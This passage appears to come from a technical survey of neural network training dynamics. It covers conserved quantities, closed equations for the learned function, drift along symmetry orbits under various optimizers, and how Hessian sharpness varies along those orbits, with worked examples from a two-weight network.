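
In the two-weight network, the conserved quantity lets us follow the slope without following the weights. Write z = ab and λ = a² − b², and let f(z) be the loss as a function of the slope. The chain rule gives ż = −(a² + b²)f′(z). Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², this becomes

ż = −√(λ² + 4z²) f′(z)

*Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) uses this equation as its introductory example. Apart from z, the equation depends on the weights only through their starting imbalance λ. At (2, 1), λ = 3 and z = 2, so the speed factor is √(9 + 16) = 5, which matches the tangent kernel there. The sign of λ has no effect, so training from (1, 2) is exactly as fast as from (2, 1).

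The imbalance also determines where the weights end up. For the target 3x, the final weights satisfy ab = 3 and still have the original value of a² − b².

| Start (a, b) | λ | Speed factor at slope 2 | Speed factor at slope 3 | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 0 | 4 | 6 | (1.73, 1.73) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 6.71 | (2.20, 1.36) |
| (4, 0.5) | 15.75 | 16.25 | 16.85 | (4.04, 0.74) |

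With the target −3x, the imbalance λ determines whether training succeeds. Runs from (√2, √2) and (2, 1) both start with the function 2x. The first has λ = 0, so its speed factor is 2|z|, which vanishes at z = 0. Its slope changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never becomes negative. The second has λ = 3, so its speed factor at z = 0 is 3. Its slope passes through zero as b changes sign, while a never falls below √3, and the run finishes near (2.20, −1.36).

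### When a closed equation exists

To ask the same question of larger networks, choose a quantity z = φ(θ) that determines the function, such as the product of the weight matrices. Let M be the Jacobian of φ times its own transpose. Under gradient flow,

ż = −M∇f(z)

M is the tangent kernel when z is the list of predictions. Like that kernel, M can differ between weight settings with the same z. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) say that a starting point has the intrinsic dynamic property if the same rule gives M from z throughout training, for every loss. The rule may depend on the starting weights.

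The simplest way to get such a rule is to reconstruct the weights from z and the conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues prove that this is possible near a starting point exactly when every nonzero change of the weights alters z or some conserved quantity to first order. In the two-weight network, only the orbit direction (−a, b) leaves z unchanged, and moving along it changes a² − b² at the rate −2(a² + b²). This rate is zero only when both weights are zero, so the weights can be recovered near any other starting point.

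A closed equation can also exist when the weights are not recoverable. In Cheng's network, no conserved quantity records how far U has rotated. But the flow gives

Q̇ = −2(GQ + QG)

which contains only Q and the derivatives of the loss. Rotations preserve lengths, so they don't affect M. More generally, Marcotte and colleagues show that any direction that changes neither z nor the conserved quantities has to leave M unchanged as well, if M is to be a smooth function of z wherever the conserved quantities have their starting values.

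ReLU networks pass the recoverability test when z lists the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. With one hidden layer and one output, each unit contributes the vector z = aw. Write λ for its value of a² − ‖w‖². Then

a² = (λ + √(λ² + 4‖z‖²))/2 and M = a²I + zzᵀ/a²

If a = 5 and w = (3, 4), then z = (15, 20) and λ = 0. The formula gives a² = 25, and dividing z by 5 recovers w.

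Marcotte and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks of any depth, for every initialization with no zero weights. They also show that, when only the path products are considered, fully connected ReLU networks with at least two units per layer conserve exactly one independent quantity per hidden unit.

However, the closed equation does not make these networks much simpler. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 89,400 weights but 78.4 million paths. The path products and the conserved quantities together determine the weights, so the equation describes the same motion in different coordinates. The loss also becomes a different function of the path products whenever a unit switches on or off for a training example.

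### Balanced linear networks

For a linear network BA, one would like an equation for the product Z = BA, which is often much smaller than the two factors together. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, the flow gives

Ż = −(BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

Call the network balanced if BᵀB = AAᵀ. This is stronger than requiring the two factors to have equal norms, and gradient flow preserves it because BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant. Balance implies ZZᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ = (BBᵀ)², so BBᵀ is the square root of ZZᵀ. Similarly, AᵀA is the square root of ZᵀZ, and the equation closes:

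Ż = −√(ZZᵀ)G − G√(ZᵀZ)

For the two-weight network this reduces to ż = −2|z|f′(z), the case λ = 0.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived the corresponding equation for N balanced layers, which Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, take as their starting point:

Ż = −Σₚ (ZZᵀ)^((N−p)/N) G (ZᵀZ)^((p−1)/N), summed over p = 1, …, N

If every layer is a single positive number, the speed factor is Nz^(2−2/N). At z = 8 it is 16 for two layers and 48 for three. At z = 0.001 it is 0.002 for two layers and 0.0003 for three, so the deeper network starts more slowly from small weights and then speeds up more sharply.

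This equation is a gradient flow on the space of products if we measure length by how far the balanced weights move. In the two-weight network, the balanced positive weights are (√z, √z). When z changes at rate ż, each weight changes at rate ż/(2√z), so the squared speed of the weights is ż²/(2z). If we use this as the squared length of ż, steepest descent on f is ż = −2zf′(z). The path from z = 1 to z = 4 then has length √2, which is the distance between the weights (1, 1) and (2, 2).

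Menon and Yu prove that, for square matrices of full rank, the map from balanced weights to their product is a Riemannian submersion. The length of ż above therefore equals the length of its horizontal lift within the balanced set, and this length is the same at all balanced weights with that product.

*Geodesics in the Deep Linear Network* (Chen, 2025) finds the shortest paths in this geometry between some pairs of products. The path between two positive diagonal matrices is the straight line between their Nth roots, with each point raised to the Nth power. With two layers (N = 2), the halfway point between slopes 1 and 4 is 1.5² = 2.25, rather than their average, 2.5.

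Marcotte and colleagues show that two layers have a closed equation even without exact balance, provided that BᵀB − AAᵀ = λI for some number λ and both factors have rank r, the number of hidden units. The same calculation as before gives ZZᵀ = (BBᵀ)² − λBBᵀ, which determines BBᵀ. They extend the result to deep networks of square matrices.

A converse holds for networks with no more hidden units than the larger of the input and output dimensions. If the factors have full rank and BᵀB − AAᵀ is not a multiple of the identity, no single rule works for all losses. The proof uses losses with kinks, which is a stricter test than using only smooth losses. The result also applies to the query-key and value-output products in attention, where a random start almost never makes this difference a multiple of the identity.

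### Linear convolutional networks

Convolutional layers restrict the weights enough to avoid most of this difficulty. Each layer slides a short list of numbers, its filter, along the signal. The stride is the distance the filter moves at each step. Without activation functions, the network is equivalent to one longer filter.

Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025), in *The Riemannian Geometry associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, give conditions under which the final filter determines its own velocity. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighboring filters. For one-dimensional signals, if every stride except possibly the last exceeds 1, these differences and the final filter determine all the layers up to signs, outside an exceptional set of final filters. The signs don't affect the tangent kernel, so the final filter follows a Riemannian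 gradient flow from any initialization, balanced or not. The metric depends on the initial norm differences, just as the speed factor √(λ² + 4z²) depends on λ. For signals of two or more dimensions, such as images, the result holds for any strides.

One-dimensional convolutional networks with strides of 1 can fail the test. Composing two such filters works like multiplying two polynomials, so swapping factors between the layers leaves the product unchanged. If the layers have different norms, the swapped network can learn at a different speed, even after its layers are rescaled to match the original norm difference. The test compares all weight settings with the same final filter, including settings that no single run would reach.

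### Wide linear networks

Marcotte and colleagues left open the case of linear networks with more hidden units than either inputs or outputs, except for networks with one input and one output, where every initialization gives a closed equation.

With two outputs, a network can correct errors in one faster than in the other. Suppose a network has one input, three hidden units and two outputs. Its outgoing weights B have rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its incoming weights A are (0, 0, 1), so the product BA is zero. For the input 1, the tangent kernel BBᵀ + ‖A‖²I has diagonal entries 5 and 2, so the network corrects errors in the first output 2.5 times as fast as errors in the second.

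Now train with three linear losses in turn. The first loss raises the first output, the second raises the second output, and the third brings both back to zero. If the gradient size multiplied by the training time is ln 4 on each of the first two legs, BBᵀ ends up rotated by 39.6 degrees. The tangent kernel changes as follows:

| | Effect on output 1 | Effect on output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in output 1, before | 5 | 0 |
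| Error in output 1, after | 3.78 | 1.47 |
| Error in output 2, before | 0 | 2 |
| Error in output 2, after | 1.47 | 3.22 |

The function is again zero and every conserved quantity has its original value, but the function now changes differently in response to the same errors. Its velocity depends on the path training took, which cannot be determined from the product or the starting weights. If the rows of B had been (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), BBᵀ would have been 4I, and rotating it would have changed nothing.

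Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, classifies the starting points of these wide networks. Let n be the number of outputs and m the number of inputs, and suppose B has rank n and A has rank m. A run keeps one smooth loss throughout, unlike the three-leg example, and a single rule must give M from Z for every such loss. Tao proves that such a rule exists in exactly two situations:

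- The rows of B and the columns of A together span n + m dimensions, and the conserved matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ has n equal positive eigenvalues and m equal negative ones. Its other eigenvalues are zero.
- The rows of B and the columns of A together span only max(n, m) dimensions, and BᵀB − AAᵀ acts as a multiple of the identity on that space.

In the example, BᵀB − AAᵀ has eigenvalues 4, 1 and −1. The two positive ones differ, so no rule exists. When a rule does exist, it has the form

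Ż = −√(σ²I + ZZᵀ)G − G√(σ²I + ZᵀZ)

where σ is half the gap between the positive and negative eigenvalues in the first situation, and half the size of the multiple in the second. The two-weight network follows the same formula with σ = |λ|/2. For λ = 3 and z = 2, it gives 2√(2.25 + 4) = 5 again.

Weights drawn from any distribution with a joint density, whether or not they are independent, have exactly equal eigenvalues with probability zero. A randomly initialized wide network therefore has no exact closed equation for the product, except when it has one input and one output.

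The theorem, however, concerns only a single exact rule that holds for all smooth losses. Tao notes that an approximate rule, or one for a particular loss, could still exist. Very wide networks are good candidates for an approximate rule. With 10 outputs, 10,000 hidden units and independent outgoing weights of variance 1/10,000, the eigenvalues of BBᵀ typically lie between about 0.94 and 1.06. The initial weights therefore nearly meet the condition of equal eigenvalues, although Tao does not bound the error of an approximate rule.

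Whether a rule exists also depends on which losses are allowed. If the loss must be linear in z and the Jacobian of φ has full row rank at the start, Tao shows that a rule always exists locally. Squared error alone can be enough to rule one out, but Tao proves this for a specially constructed three-weight model, not for wide linear networks. The classification also doesn't cover initializations where B or A individually lacks full rank, such as the usual B = 0 in LoRA.

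We get a closed equation if we track BBᵀ and AᵀA along with the product BA, an approach Tao credits to Zhang and Peyré. The rates of change of all three matrices depend only on these matrices and on G. For 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the three matrices have at most 315,615 independent entries, however many hidden units the network has.

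## How practical training drifts along orbits

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance λ = a² − b² of the two-weight network fixed, but practical training does not. It takes finite steps, estimates gradients from minibatches, and often adds weight decay, momentum or Adam's rescaling. Each of these can change λ. Changing λ at a fixed slope z moves the weights along the orbit, which leaves the current predictions unchanged but affects later ones, because under gradient flow the slope changes at a rate proportional to √(λ² + 4z²).

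### Finite steps

Let r be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. One gradient descent step takes (a, b) to (a − ηrb, b − ηra). When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel:

λ_new = (1 − η²r²)λ

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this identity to study training with steps of any size. At (2, 1) with target 3, r is −1. A step with η = 0.1 leads to (2.1, 1.2), and λ falls from 3 to 2.97. Later steps reduce λ less because their errors are smaller. The weights settle near (2.197, 1.366) with λ ≈ 2.962, while gradient flow would end at (2.203, 1.362) with λ = 3. If the target then changed and both networks were trained by gradient flow, the one previously trained with η = 0.1 would start learning about 0.25% more slowly.

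A standard correction to gradient flow explains why the weights drift toward balance. Kunin and colleagues describe how gradient descent stays close to the gradient flow of a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². In the two-weight network, the extra term is (η/4)r²(a² + b²). Along an orbit, r is constant, but a² + b² is smallest where the weights are balanced. The extra term therefore does not share the symmetry of L, and it pulls the weights toward balance.

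In larger networks, a training step can also move the weights away from balance. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) derives the change in ‖w‖² − a² per step as η²(‖G_w‖² − G_a²), where G_w and G_a are the gradients. This change need not reduce the imbalance. For example, a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs is balanced when its incoming weight is 1 and its outgoing weights are (1, 0). For the input 1 and the targets (1, 1), the gradient is zero for the incoming weight and (0, −1) for the outgoing ones. A step with η = 0.1 changes the outgoing weights to (1, 0.1), which makes their squared length 0.01 larger than that of the incoming weight. Hofmann's formula for such networks contains a term of this kind whenever the error and the outgoing weights point in different directions.

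Each step changes λ by an amount proportional to η², but a smaller η requires more steps to converge, so the total drift of a run that converges is roughly proportional to η. In the example, the imbalance shrinks by a total of 0.038 when η is 0.1 and about 0.0028 when η is 0.01.

Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured the total drift in small networks. Most of the 23 experiments trained two-layer networks by full-batch gradient descent on 200 synthetic points in 20 dimensions. The conserved quantity was the difference between the squared norms of neighboring layers. In the main experiment, its drift grew as η^1.16 over four orders of magnitude of the learning rate η. The exponent rose with depth, from 1.07 for two layers to 1.72 for eight. We expect an exponent of 1 if every run converges, and 2 if every run stops after the same number of steps,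 long before converging. Real runs mix the two cases because networks learn some features of the data quickly and others slowly.

Medeiros also derives how much each feature contributes, but the derivation has a gap. In a linear network with suitably aligned layers, each feature evolves like a separate two-weight network. By the identity above, a feature that starts balanced stays balanced, so each feature's contribution should be proportional to its starting imbalance. Medeiros's final formula for nearly balanced layers omits that factor. The formula's predictions correlate with the measured contributions (R = 0.85 for linear networks), but the derivation does not explain why.

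### Growing norms before normalization

For a unit's incoming weights w before batch normalization, the gradient is at right angles to w. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖G_w‖²

Every step with a nonzero gradient makes w longer. If w = (3, 4) and the gradient has length 1, a step with η = 0.1 raises the squared length from 25 to 25.01.

The function does not depend on the length of w, but the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² does. Let g be the gradient's length when w has length 1, so that ‖G_w‖ = g/‖w‖, and suppose g stays constant. Then ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²g² per step. After a large number n of steps, the effective learning rate is close to 1/(g√(2n)), which does not depend on η. So if η is too high, the growth of w brings the effective learning rate down. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* compares this mechanism to RMSProp, which divides each update by the root of a running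 average of squared gradients. The squared length of w also accumulates squared gradients and divides the update.

The paper traces the effect to a mismatch between the loss and the learning rule. A finite step adds an acceleration term (η/2)θ̈ to gradient flow at the next order in η. This gives the equation of a damped particle whose potential energy is the loss and whose kinetic energy is proportional to ‖θ̇‖². A rotation of the weights that preserves the loss also preserves the kinetic energy. Scaling weights before a normalization layer preserves the loss but changes the kinetic energy, which the paper calls kinetic symmetry breaking. Its demonstration compares two training runs of the image classifier VGG11 with batch normalization, started from weights that differ only in scale. Their losses are equal at first and then separate. The experiment does not isolate the effect of finite steps,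 because the runs have different effective learning rates from the start and would separate under gradient flow too.

### Weight decay

Weight decay subtracts ηω times the current weights at every step, where ω sets its strength. In the two-weight network the identity becomes

λ_new = ((1 − ηω)² − η²r²)λ

With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.01, λ halves about every 346 steps once the error is small. Finite steps shrink λ faster than weight decay does only while |r| is above about 0.45.

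Weight decay also differs from finite steps because it gives the weights a vertical velocity that remains as η shrinks to zero. At (2, 1), it pulls the weights in the direction (−2, −1). This pull is the sum of a vertical part (−1.2, 0.6), which moves the weights toward balance, and a horizontal part (−0.8, −1.6), which lowers the slope.

For weights before batch normalization, the pull is entirely vertical, because the orbit direction is w itself. It opposes the growth from finite steps, and Kunin and colleagues combine the two effects in one equation:

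d‖w‖²/dt = −2ω‖w‖² + η‖G_w‖²

One step advances t by η. When the two terms cancel, each step turns w by about √(2ηω) radians, regardless of the data. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.0001, this is 0.0045 radians, or a quarter of a degree. Halving the weight decay therefore slows the turning as much as halving the learning rate does, although neither the loss nor the network's function depends on the length of w. The length adjusts slowly. If g is constant, a small deviation from the equilibrium length takes about 1/(4ηω) steps, here 25,000, to shrink to a third of its size.

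Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 images and several strengths of weight decay. Their theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights in the version with batch normalization. Individual weights moved erratically, but the plotted combinations followed smooth curves that almost exactly matched the predictions.

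The whole course of the column sums of the last layer, which feeds a softmax, can be predicted from the initial weights. The sums decay as e^(−ωt), and finite steps do not disturb them because each column of the gradient sums to zero. The predictions for norms and norm differences also use the gradient norms recorded during the run, so nobody could have computed those curves before training. Their success still confirms that the equations account for the drift.

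### Momentum and Adam

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of gradients. Each step multiplies the old sum by β and adds the new gradient. Every gradient is horizontal at the point where it is computed, but the orbit direction changes as the weights move. After the first step from (2, 1), the stored gradient still pushes the weights along (1, 2). The orbit direction at the new point (2.1, 1.2) is (−2.1, 1.2), and its dot product with (1, 2) is 0.3 rather than 0. The next update therefore has a small vertical part, which here points toward balance.

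*Noether's Learning Dynamics* approximates training with momentum by the equation

(η/2)(1 + β)θ̈ + (1 − β)θ̇ = −∇L

without weight decay. To get the same overall speed from plain gradient descent, one would use the learning rate η/(1 − β). For small steps, the equation implies that momentum makes λ drift (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as fast as this plain run, a factor of 19 for the common choice β = 0.9.

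Strong momentum combined with weight decay can make a quantity overshoot. Kunin and colleagues found that the column sums of VGG-16's last layer oscillated with ω = 0.005 and β = 0.99, but decayed without oscillating when β was 0 or 0.9.

Adam can move the weights along the orbit much faster than gradient descent. With target 3 and Adam's small constant ε set to zero, its first step from (2, 1) raises both weights by η. The step's direction, (1, 1), has the vertical part (0.4, −0.2), which raises the larger weight and lowers the smaller one. With η = 0.1, Adam's step raises λ from 3 to 3.2, whereas a gradient descent step lowers it to 2.97.

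Smaller steps do not prevent this drift. If every step raises both weights equally, the conserved quantity is a − b instead of a² − b². Even infinitely small steps of this kind move the weights from (2, 1) to (2.303, 1.303), where λ is 3.61. In Medeiros's experiments, the total drift under Adam grew only as η^0.56. An exponent below 1 is plausible when an optimizer's drift per step is proportional to η, because about 1/η such steps add up to a total that hardly depends on η.

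For a matrix product BA, Singh considers flows that multiply each entry of the gradient by its own positive number. These flows conserve the imbalance, BᵀB − AAᵀ, when all the multipliers are equal, but otherwise it can drift. Muon and Shampoo do not conserve it. In Singh's matrix-recovery experiment, both started with almost no imbalance and ended with far more than gradient descent did. Muon still recovered the matrix almost exactly, so a good solution does not require B and A to be balanced.

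### Noise in the gradients

Minibatch gradients are perpendicular to the orbit, so sampling noise moves the weights along it only through the finite size of the steps. The factor 1 − η²r² applies at each minibatch with its own value of r, and it does not depend on the sign of r.

The drift stops if the network can fit every example, because r then goes to zero for all of them, but it continues if the examples conflict. Suppose half the examples with input 1 have target 2 and the other half have target 4. The best slope is 3, but at that slope each single-example step has r = 1 or r = −1. With η = 0.01, λ halves roughly every 7,000 steps while the slope fluctuates around 3. At slope 3, gradient flow on the average loss would not move the weights.

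Hofmann works out the case of target 1 with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to the target at every step. Near balance, with small noise and η below 1, λ shrinks at an average rate of about η²s²/(1 − η) per step. Simulations at four noise levels between 0.01 and 0.08 agree closely with the theory. This formula fails as η approaches 1, and at η = 1 the predicted rate is about 0.676s, which is proportional to s rather than s².

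Noise does not always lead to equal norms. For a ReLU unit, the average drift stops when ‖G_w‖² and G_a² have the same expected value, a condition known as noise equilibrium. Suppose the network already computes the right function, the labels contain independent noise e, and the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. On an input x that switches the unit on, G_w is −aex and G_a is −e(w·x). Their expected squares are equal when

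‖w‖² = d·a²

The drift from label noise raises ‖w‖² relative to a² when ‖w‖² is less than da², and lowers it when ‖w‖² is greater. With d = 784 coordinates, the drift therefore moves the unit toward incoming weights whose norm is 28 times the size of its outgoing weight. This is a definite point on the orbit, but it is the balanced point, where ‖w‖² = a², only when d = 1.

Position on the orbit also affects how much minibatch noise changes the function. In the two-weight network, a minibatch with derivative r changes the slope by −ηr(a² + b²) to first order, so the same noise causes larger fluctuations at (4, 0.5) than at (2, 1). Miyagawa (2026) shows in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* that stochastic gradient descent can be described on the quotient alone, up to small corrections, if the average and covariance of the projected steps depend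 only on the orbit. ReLU networks do not automatically meet this condition.

### Noise in the weights and the volume of orbits

Noise added directly to the weights can have a vertical part. The two-weight network shows why such noise can change the function even though vertical velocities cannot. A straight step ε(−a, b) multiplies the slope by 1 − ε², whatever the sign of ε. If the weights start at slope 2 and take N steps of size 1/N in one direction, the slope stays ever closer to 2 as N grows. If they take N steps of size 1/√N with random signs, it does not:

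| Number of steps N | Slope after random steps of 1/√N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.735 |

Random steps partly cancel, so they have to be larger to cover a comparable distance. Their squares then add up to 1 no matter how finely we divide the motion, and the slope tends to 2/e ≈ 0.736 instead of 2.

Itô calculus describes the limit. Let B be Brownian motion and let vertical noise of strength σ move the weights by da = −σa dB and db = σb dB. The square of dB counts as dt, so the product rule has an additional term:

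d(ab) = a db + b da + da db = −σ²ab dt

The random terms cancel, and the slope decays steadily. This decay occurs because each random step follows a straight line from the current point. Noise that follows the curved orbit (the Stratonovich convention) leaves the slope at 2. Independent noise of equal strength in a and b also causes no average drift in the slope, because the second-order effect of its horizontal part cancels the decay.

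Whether vertical noise shrinks or enlarges the function depends on how the orbit curves. Menon gives the example of a point on a sphere that takes random steps in the tangent plane. Each step ends slightly outside the sphere, so in d dimensions the radius r grows at the rate (d − 1)/(2r). Rotation orbits in neural networks behave similarly. In a two-layer linear network, straight steps along these orbits enlarge the product, while straight steps along the hyperbolas of the two-weight network shrink it.

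For balanced deep linear networks with N square layers, Menon and Yu connect this outward push to the size of the orbits. The balanced weights with a given product form an orbit of rotations and reflections, which has a finite volume. They define the entropy S of the product as the logarithm of that volume. If the product has distinct positive singular values s₁ > s₂ > …, then

S = constant + ½ Σ log[(sᵢ² − sⱼ²)/(sᵢ^(2/N) − sⱼ^(2/N))], summed over i < j

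With two layers of 2 × 2 matrices, the orbit's volume is proportional to √(s₁ + s₂), so doubling both singular values makes the volume √2 times as large. Menon shows that when noise acts only along the orbits, the product follows gradient descent on the free energy L − S/β, where a smaller β means stronger noise. When many products fit the data equally well, the noise pushes the product toward those with larger orbits.

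The two-weight network has no useful entropy of this kind, because its rescaling orbits are infinitely long and only two isolated balanced settings share each nonzero slope. The theory also doesn't describe ordinary minibatch noise, which has no vertical part. Menon compares the assumed noise to rounding errors and distinguishes the model from minibatch training.

### Large steps at the edge of stability

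Drift can be much larger when training oscillates. The sharpness of a loss is its largest second derivative in any direction. Near a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step. Full-batch training of neural networks often raises the sharpness to about 2/η and then keeps lowering the loss over many steps while the weights oscillate, a regime called the edge of stability.

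When the two-weight network fits the target y for the input 1, its sharpness is a² + b². Gradient descent can therefore settle only at solutions with

|λ| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²)

For y = 3 and η = 0.1, the limit on the imbalance λ is 19.1. Hofmann describes training that starts near a solution slightly beyond the limit. The error grows and alternates in sign, and each step multiplies λ by 1 − η²r². The drop in λ lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out. With y = 1 and η = 0.5, the sharpness threshold is 4. Hofmann's approximation predicts that a run starting at sharpness 4.1 ends near 3.9, with λ reduced from about 3.58 to 3.35. The function is almost the same as before, but the tangent kernel is 5% smaller, so the network corrects new errors more slowly.

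The mechanism fails if the error is too large, because the factor 1 − η²r² shrinks λ only while η|r| is below √2. In the run from (8, 0.25) toward 3x with η = 0.1, the first two steps lower λ from 63.9 to 44.7. The slope is then −24.6, which makes η|r| 2.76, so the third step takes λ to about −296.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis study the same drift with the central flow, an equation for the average path through the oscillations. It adds a force to gradient flow that lowers the sharpness. For the two-weight network with one oscillating direction, they prove that this force always reduces the size of the imbalance. Their three runs, with target 1 and learning rates between 0.90 and 0.96, end on the limit above, whereas Hofmann's bursts carry the weights past it. The central flow leaves out this overshoot because it holds the sharpness at 2/η while the oscillation lasts. It also predicts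 no drift below the threshold, where the exact identity still gives a small one, such as the fall from 3 to 2.962.

The next experiments use larger models, with three random seeds for each. In a matrix product with two hidden units, gradient flow conserves three independent numbers. Although the oscillation stayed in a single weight direction, no fixed combination of the three numbers was conserved over the whole run. In a ReLU network with three hidden units and 24 training examples, the drift of each unit's norm difference matched the formula in both sign and size. The formula assumes that no unit switches on or off for any example during an oscillation, and the longer runs violated that condition within ten steps.

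*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives a similar account of linear networks with several parallel pathways. Its approximate equation predicts full balance at a critical learning rate and partial balance at intermediate ones, because the drift stops once the sharpness falls to 2/η. In the two-weight network, the corresponding critical rate is η = 1/y, where the limit on |λ| reaches zero.

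Medeiros reports 5,500 times as much drift at the edge of stability, but part of such an increase comes from the larger learning rate. If drift grows as η^1.16, raising η about 1,700-fold would produce the same increase without any oscillation. The exact identities for the two-weight network are stronger evidence that oscillation itself drives the drift, because they show that λ shrinks with every swing at a fixed learning rate.

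## Curvature, gradient scores and representations that vary along an orbit

Drift along an orbit changes the sharpness of the two-weight network but leaves the slope ab fixed. Sharpness is therefore a property of the weights, yet researchers often use it as evidence about the function, for example to predict how well a network will do on new data. Gradient sizes and patterns of hidden activity have the same problem.

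### The Hessian along an orbit

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. From here on, H stands for this matrix and not for the horizontal space. Let γ(t) be a curve inside the orbit that starts at θ with velocity v. The loss is constant along the curve, so its first two derivatives in t are zero. The first gives ∇L·v = 0, and the second gives

vᵀHv = −∇L·γ″

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the loss has no curvature along the orbit. Elsewhere the result depends on how the orbit bends. For the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 3)², the orbit curve (2e⁻ᵗ, eᵗ) starts at (2, 1) with velocity (−2, 1) and second derivative (2, 1). The gradient there is (−1, −2), so

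vᵀHv = −(−1, −2)·(2, 1) = 4

This is positive because a straight step ε(−2, 1) leaves the orbit and lowers the slope to 2 − 2ε², farther from the target of 3. At (4, 1) the slope is above the target, so a step along the orbit's tangent lowers the loss, and vᵀHv is −8.

Dong and Cheng overlook the bending term. They observe that the first two derivatives of the loss along an orbit curve are zero and conclude that a degenerate Hessian is "unavoidable" under symmetry. This is correct at stationary points, the setting of their corollary, but they also state it for regular points in general. At (2, 1) the Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 4) and eigenvalues of about 0.70 and 4.30, so it has no flat direction.

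For this loss, H = JᵀJ + rS, where r is the error ab − 3 and S is the matrix of second derivatives of ab. The first term always maps the orbit direction to zero because J does. The 4 comes entirely from the second term, which is zero when the network fits the data exactly.

The loss has zero curvature along a straight orbit. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax layer's weights doesn't change the gradient, so Hv = 0 at every point, where v is the direction of the shift. For weights w before batch normalization, wᵀHw = 0 everywhere, but Hw = −∇L. So w is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero only where the gradient is zero.

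Symmetries can also help estimate a Hessian that is too large to compute. Artemev and colleagues average over an orbit, so the result must respect the symmetry and has few numbers to determine. For a 3 × 4 output matrix, the Hessian block has 144 entries. Averaging over permutations of the hidden units leaves 32 numbers, and adding sign flips leaves 16. Using a larger group reduces accuracy because its orbits reach farther from the current weights, and distant gradients provide little information about local curvature.

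### Sharpness and generalization

Many researchers have proposed that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region, where small weight changes barely raise the loss. Kim traces the standard objection to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. The objection is that a symmetry can change the sharpness without changing the function, and therefore without changing its error on new data.

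In the two-weight network, the settings (3, 1) and (6, 0.5) both compute 3x and fit the target perfectly. The top eigenvalue of H, a² + b², is 10 at the first and 36.25 at the second.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a general formula for symmetries of the form e^{λA}, where A is a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors nᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ. Moving the weights along the orbit by λ changes the trace of the Hessian to

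Σ e^{−2λμᵢ} nᵢᵀHnᵢ

At a minimum of the loss, the terms nᵢᵀHnᵢ cannot be negative, so unless AH is zero, the trace grows without limit in at least one direction along the orbit. For the two-weight network it grows in both directions, and no equivalent setting is flatter than the balanced one. For weights before batch normalization, doubling w divides the curvature by four, so scaling up w can make the curvature arbitrarily small without changing the function.

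The objection does not rule out a correlation between flatness and generalization among networks trained in the same way. Sharpness affects training. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent can settle at (3, 1) but not at (6, 0.5). A training method that tends to reach flat settings may also tend to produce certain functions. But a measured sharpness of 36.25 is not by itself evidence that 3x will do badly on new data.

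One remedy is to measure weight changes relative to the weights. Sharpness is usually defined as the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes adaptive sharpness, a 2021 variant that first normalizes the weight changes. If each change is measured as a fraction of its own weight, the top eigenvalue at a perfect fit becomes 2(ab)², which is 18 at both (3, 1) and (6, 0.5).

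This version is invariant to rescaling but not to rotation. For example, a linear network with two hidden units, incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1) computes 2x. Rotating the hidden basis by 45 degrees changes both weight vectors to (√2, 0). The network still computes 2x, but the relative measure doubles from 4 to 8. Ordinary sharpness is 4 in both cases, but it changes under rescaling.

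Another approach considers sharpness together with the size of the weights. *Rényi Sharpness* quotes a generalization bound by Foret and colleagues that includes both the sharpness and a term that grows with the squared norm of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies an idealized learner that minimizes a combination of training loss, norm and sharpness. It argues that the combination is more robust to rescaling because changes that reduce either the norm or the sharpness often increase the other.

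This works for weights before batch normalization, where doubling w multiplies the squared norm by four and divides the curvature by four. It fails for the two-weight network, where the sharpness at a perfect fit and the squared norm are both a² + b², so they rise together. The same paper notes that its transformer constructions have equivalents with both lower sharpness and lower norm.

One can also take the smallest value on the orbit, as Dong and Cheng propose for measures of complexity. For 3x, the smallest top eigenvalue is 6, at (√3, √3). Because test loss is the same along an orbit, a generalization bound that holds at every equivalent setting can use the setting that makes the bound tightest. But the smallest value is useless for weights before batch normalization, because their curvature can approach zero whatever function the network computes.

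### The Hessian on the quotient

Deleting the orbit direction from the Hessian can still leave equivalent points with different curvature. At (3, 1) and (6, 0.5), the deleted direction has eigenvalue zero, so the top eigenvalues are still 10 and 36.25. For the curvatures to match, the lengths of the remaining directions also have to agree between equivalent points.

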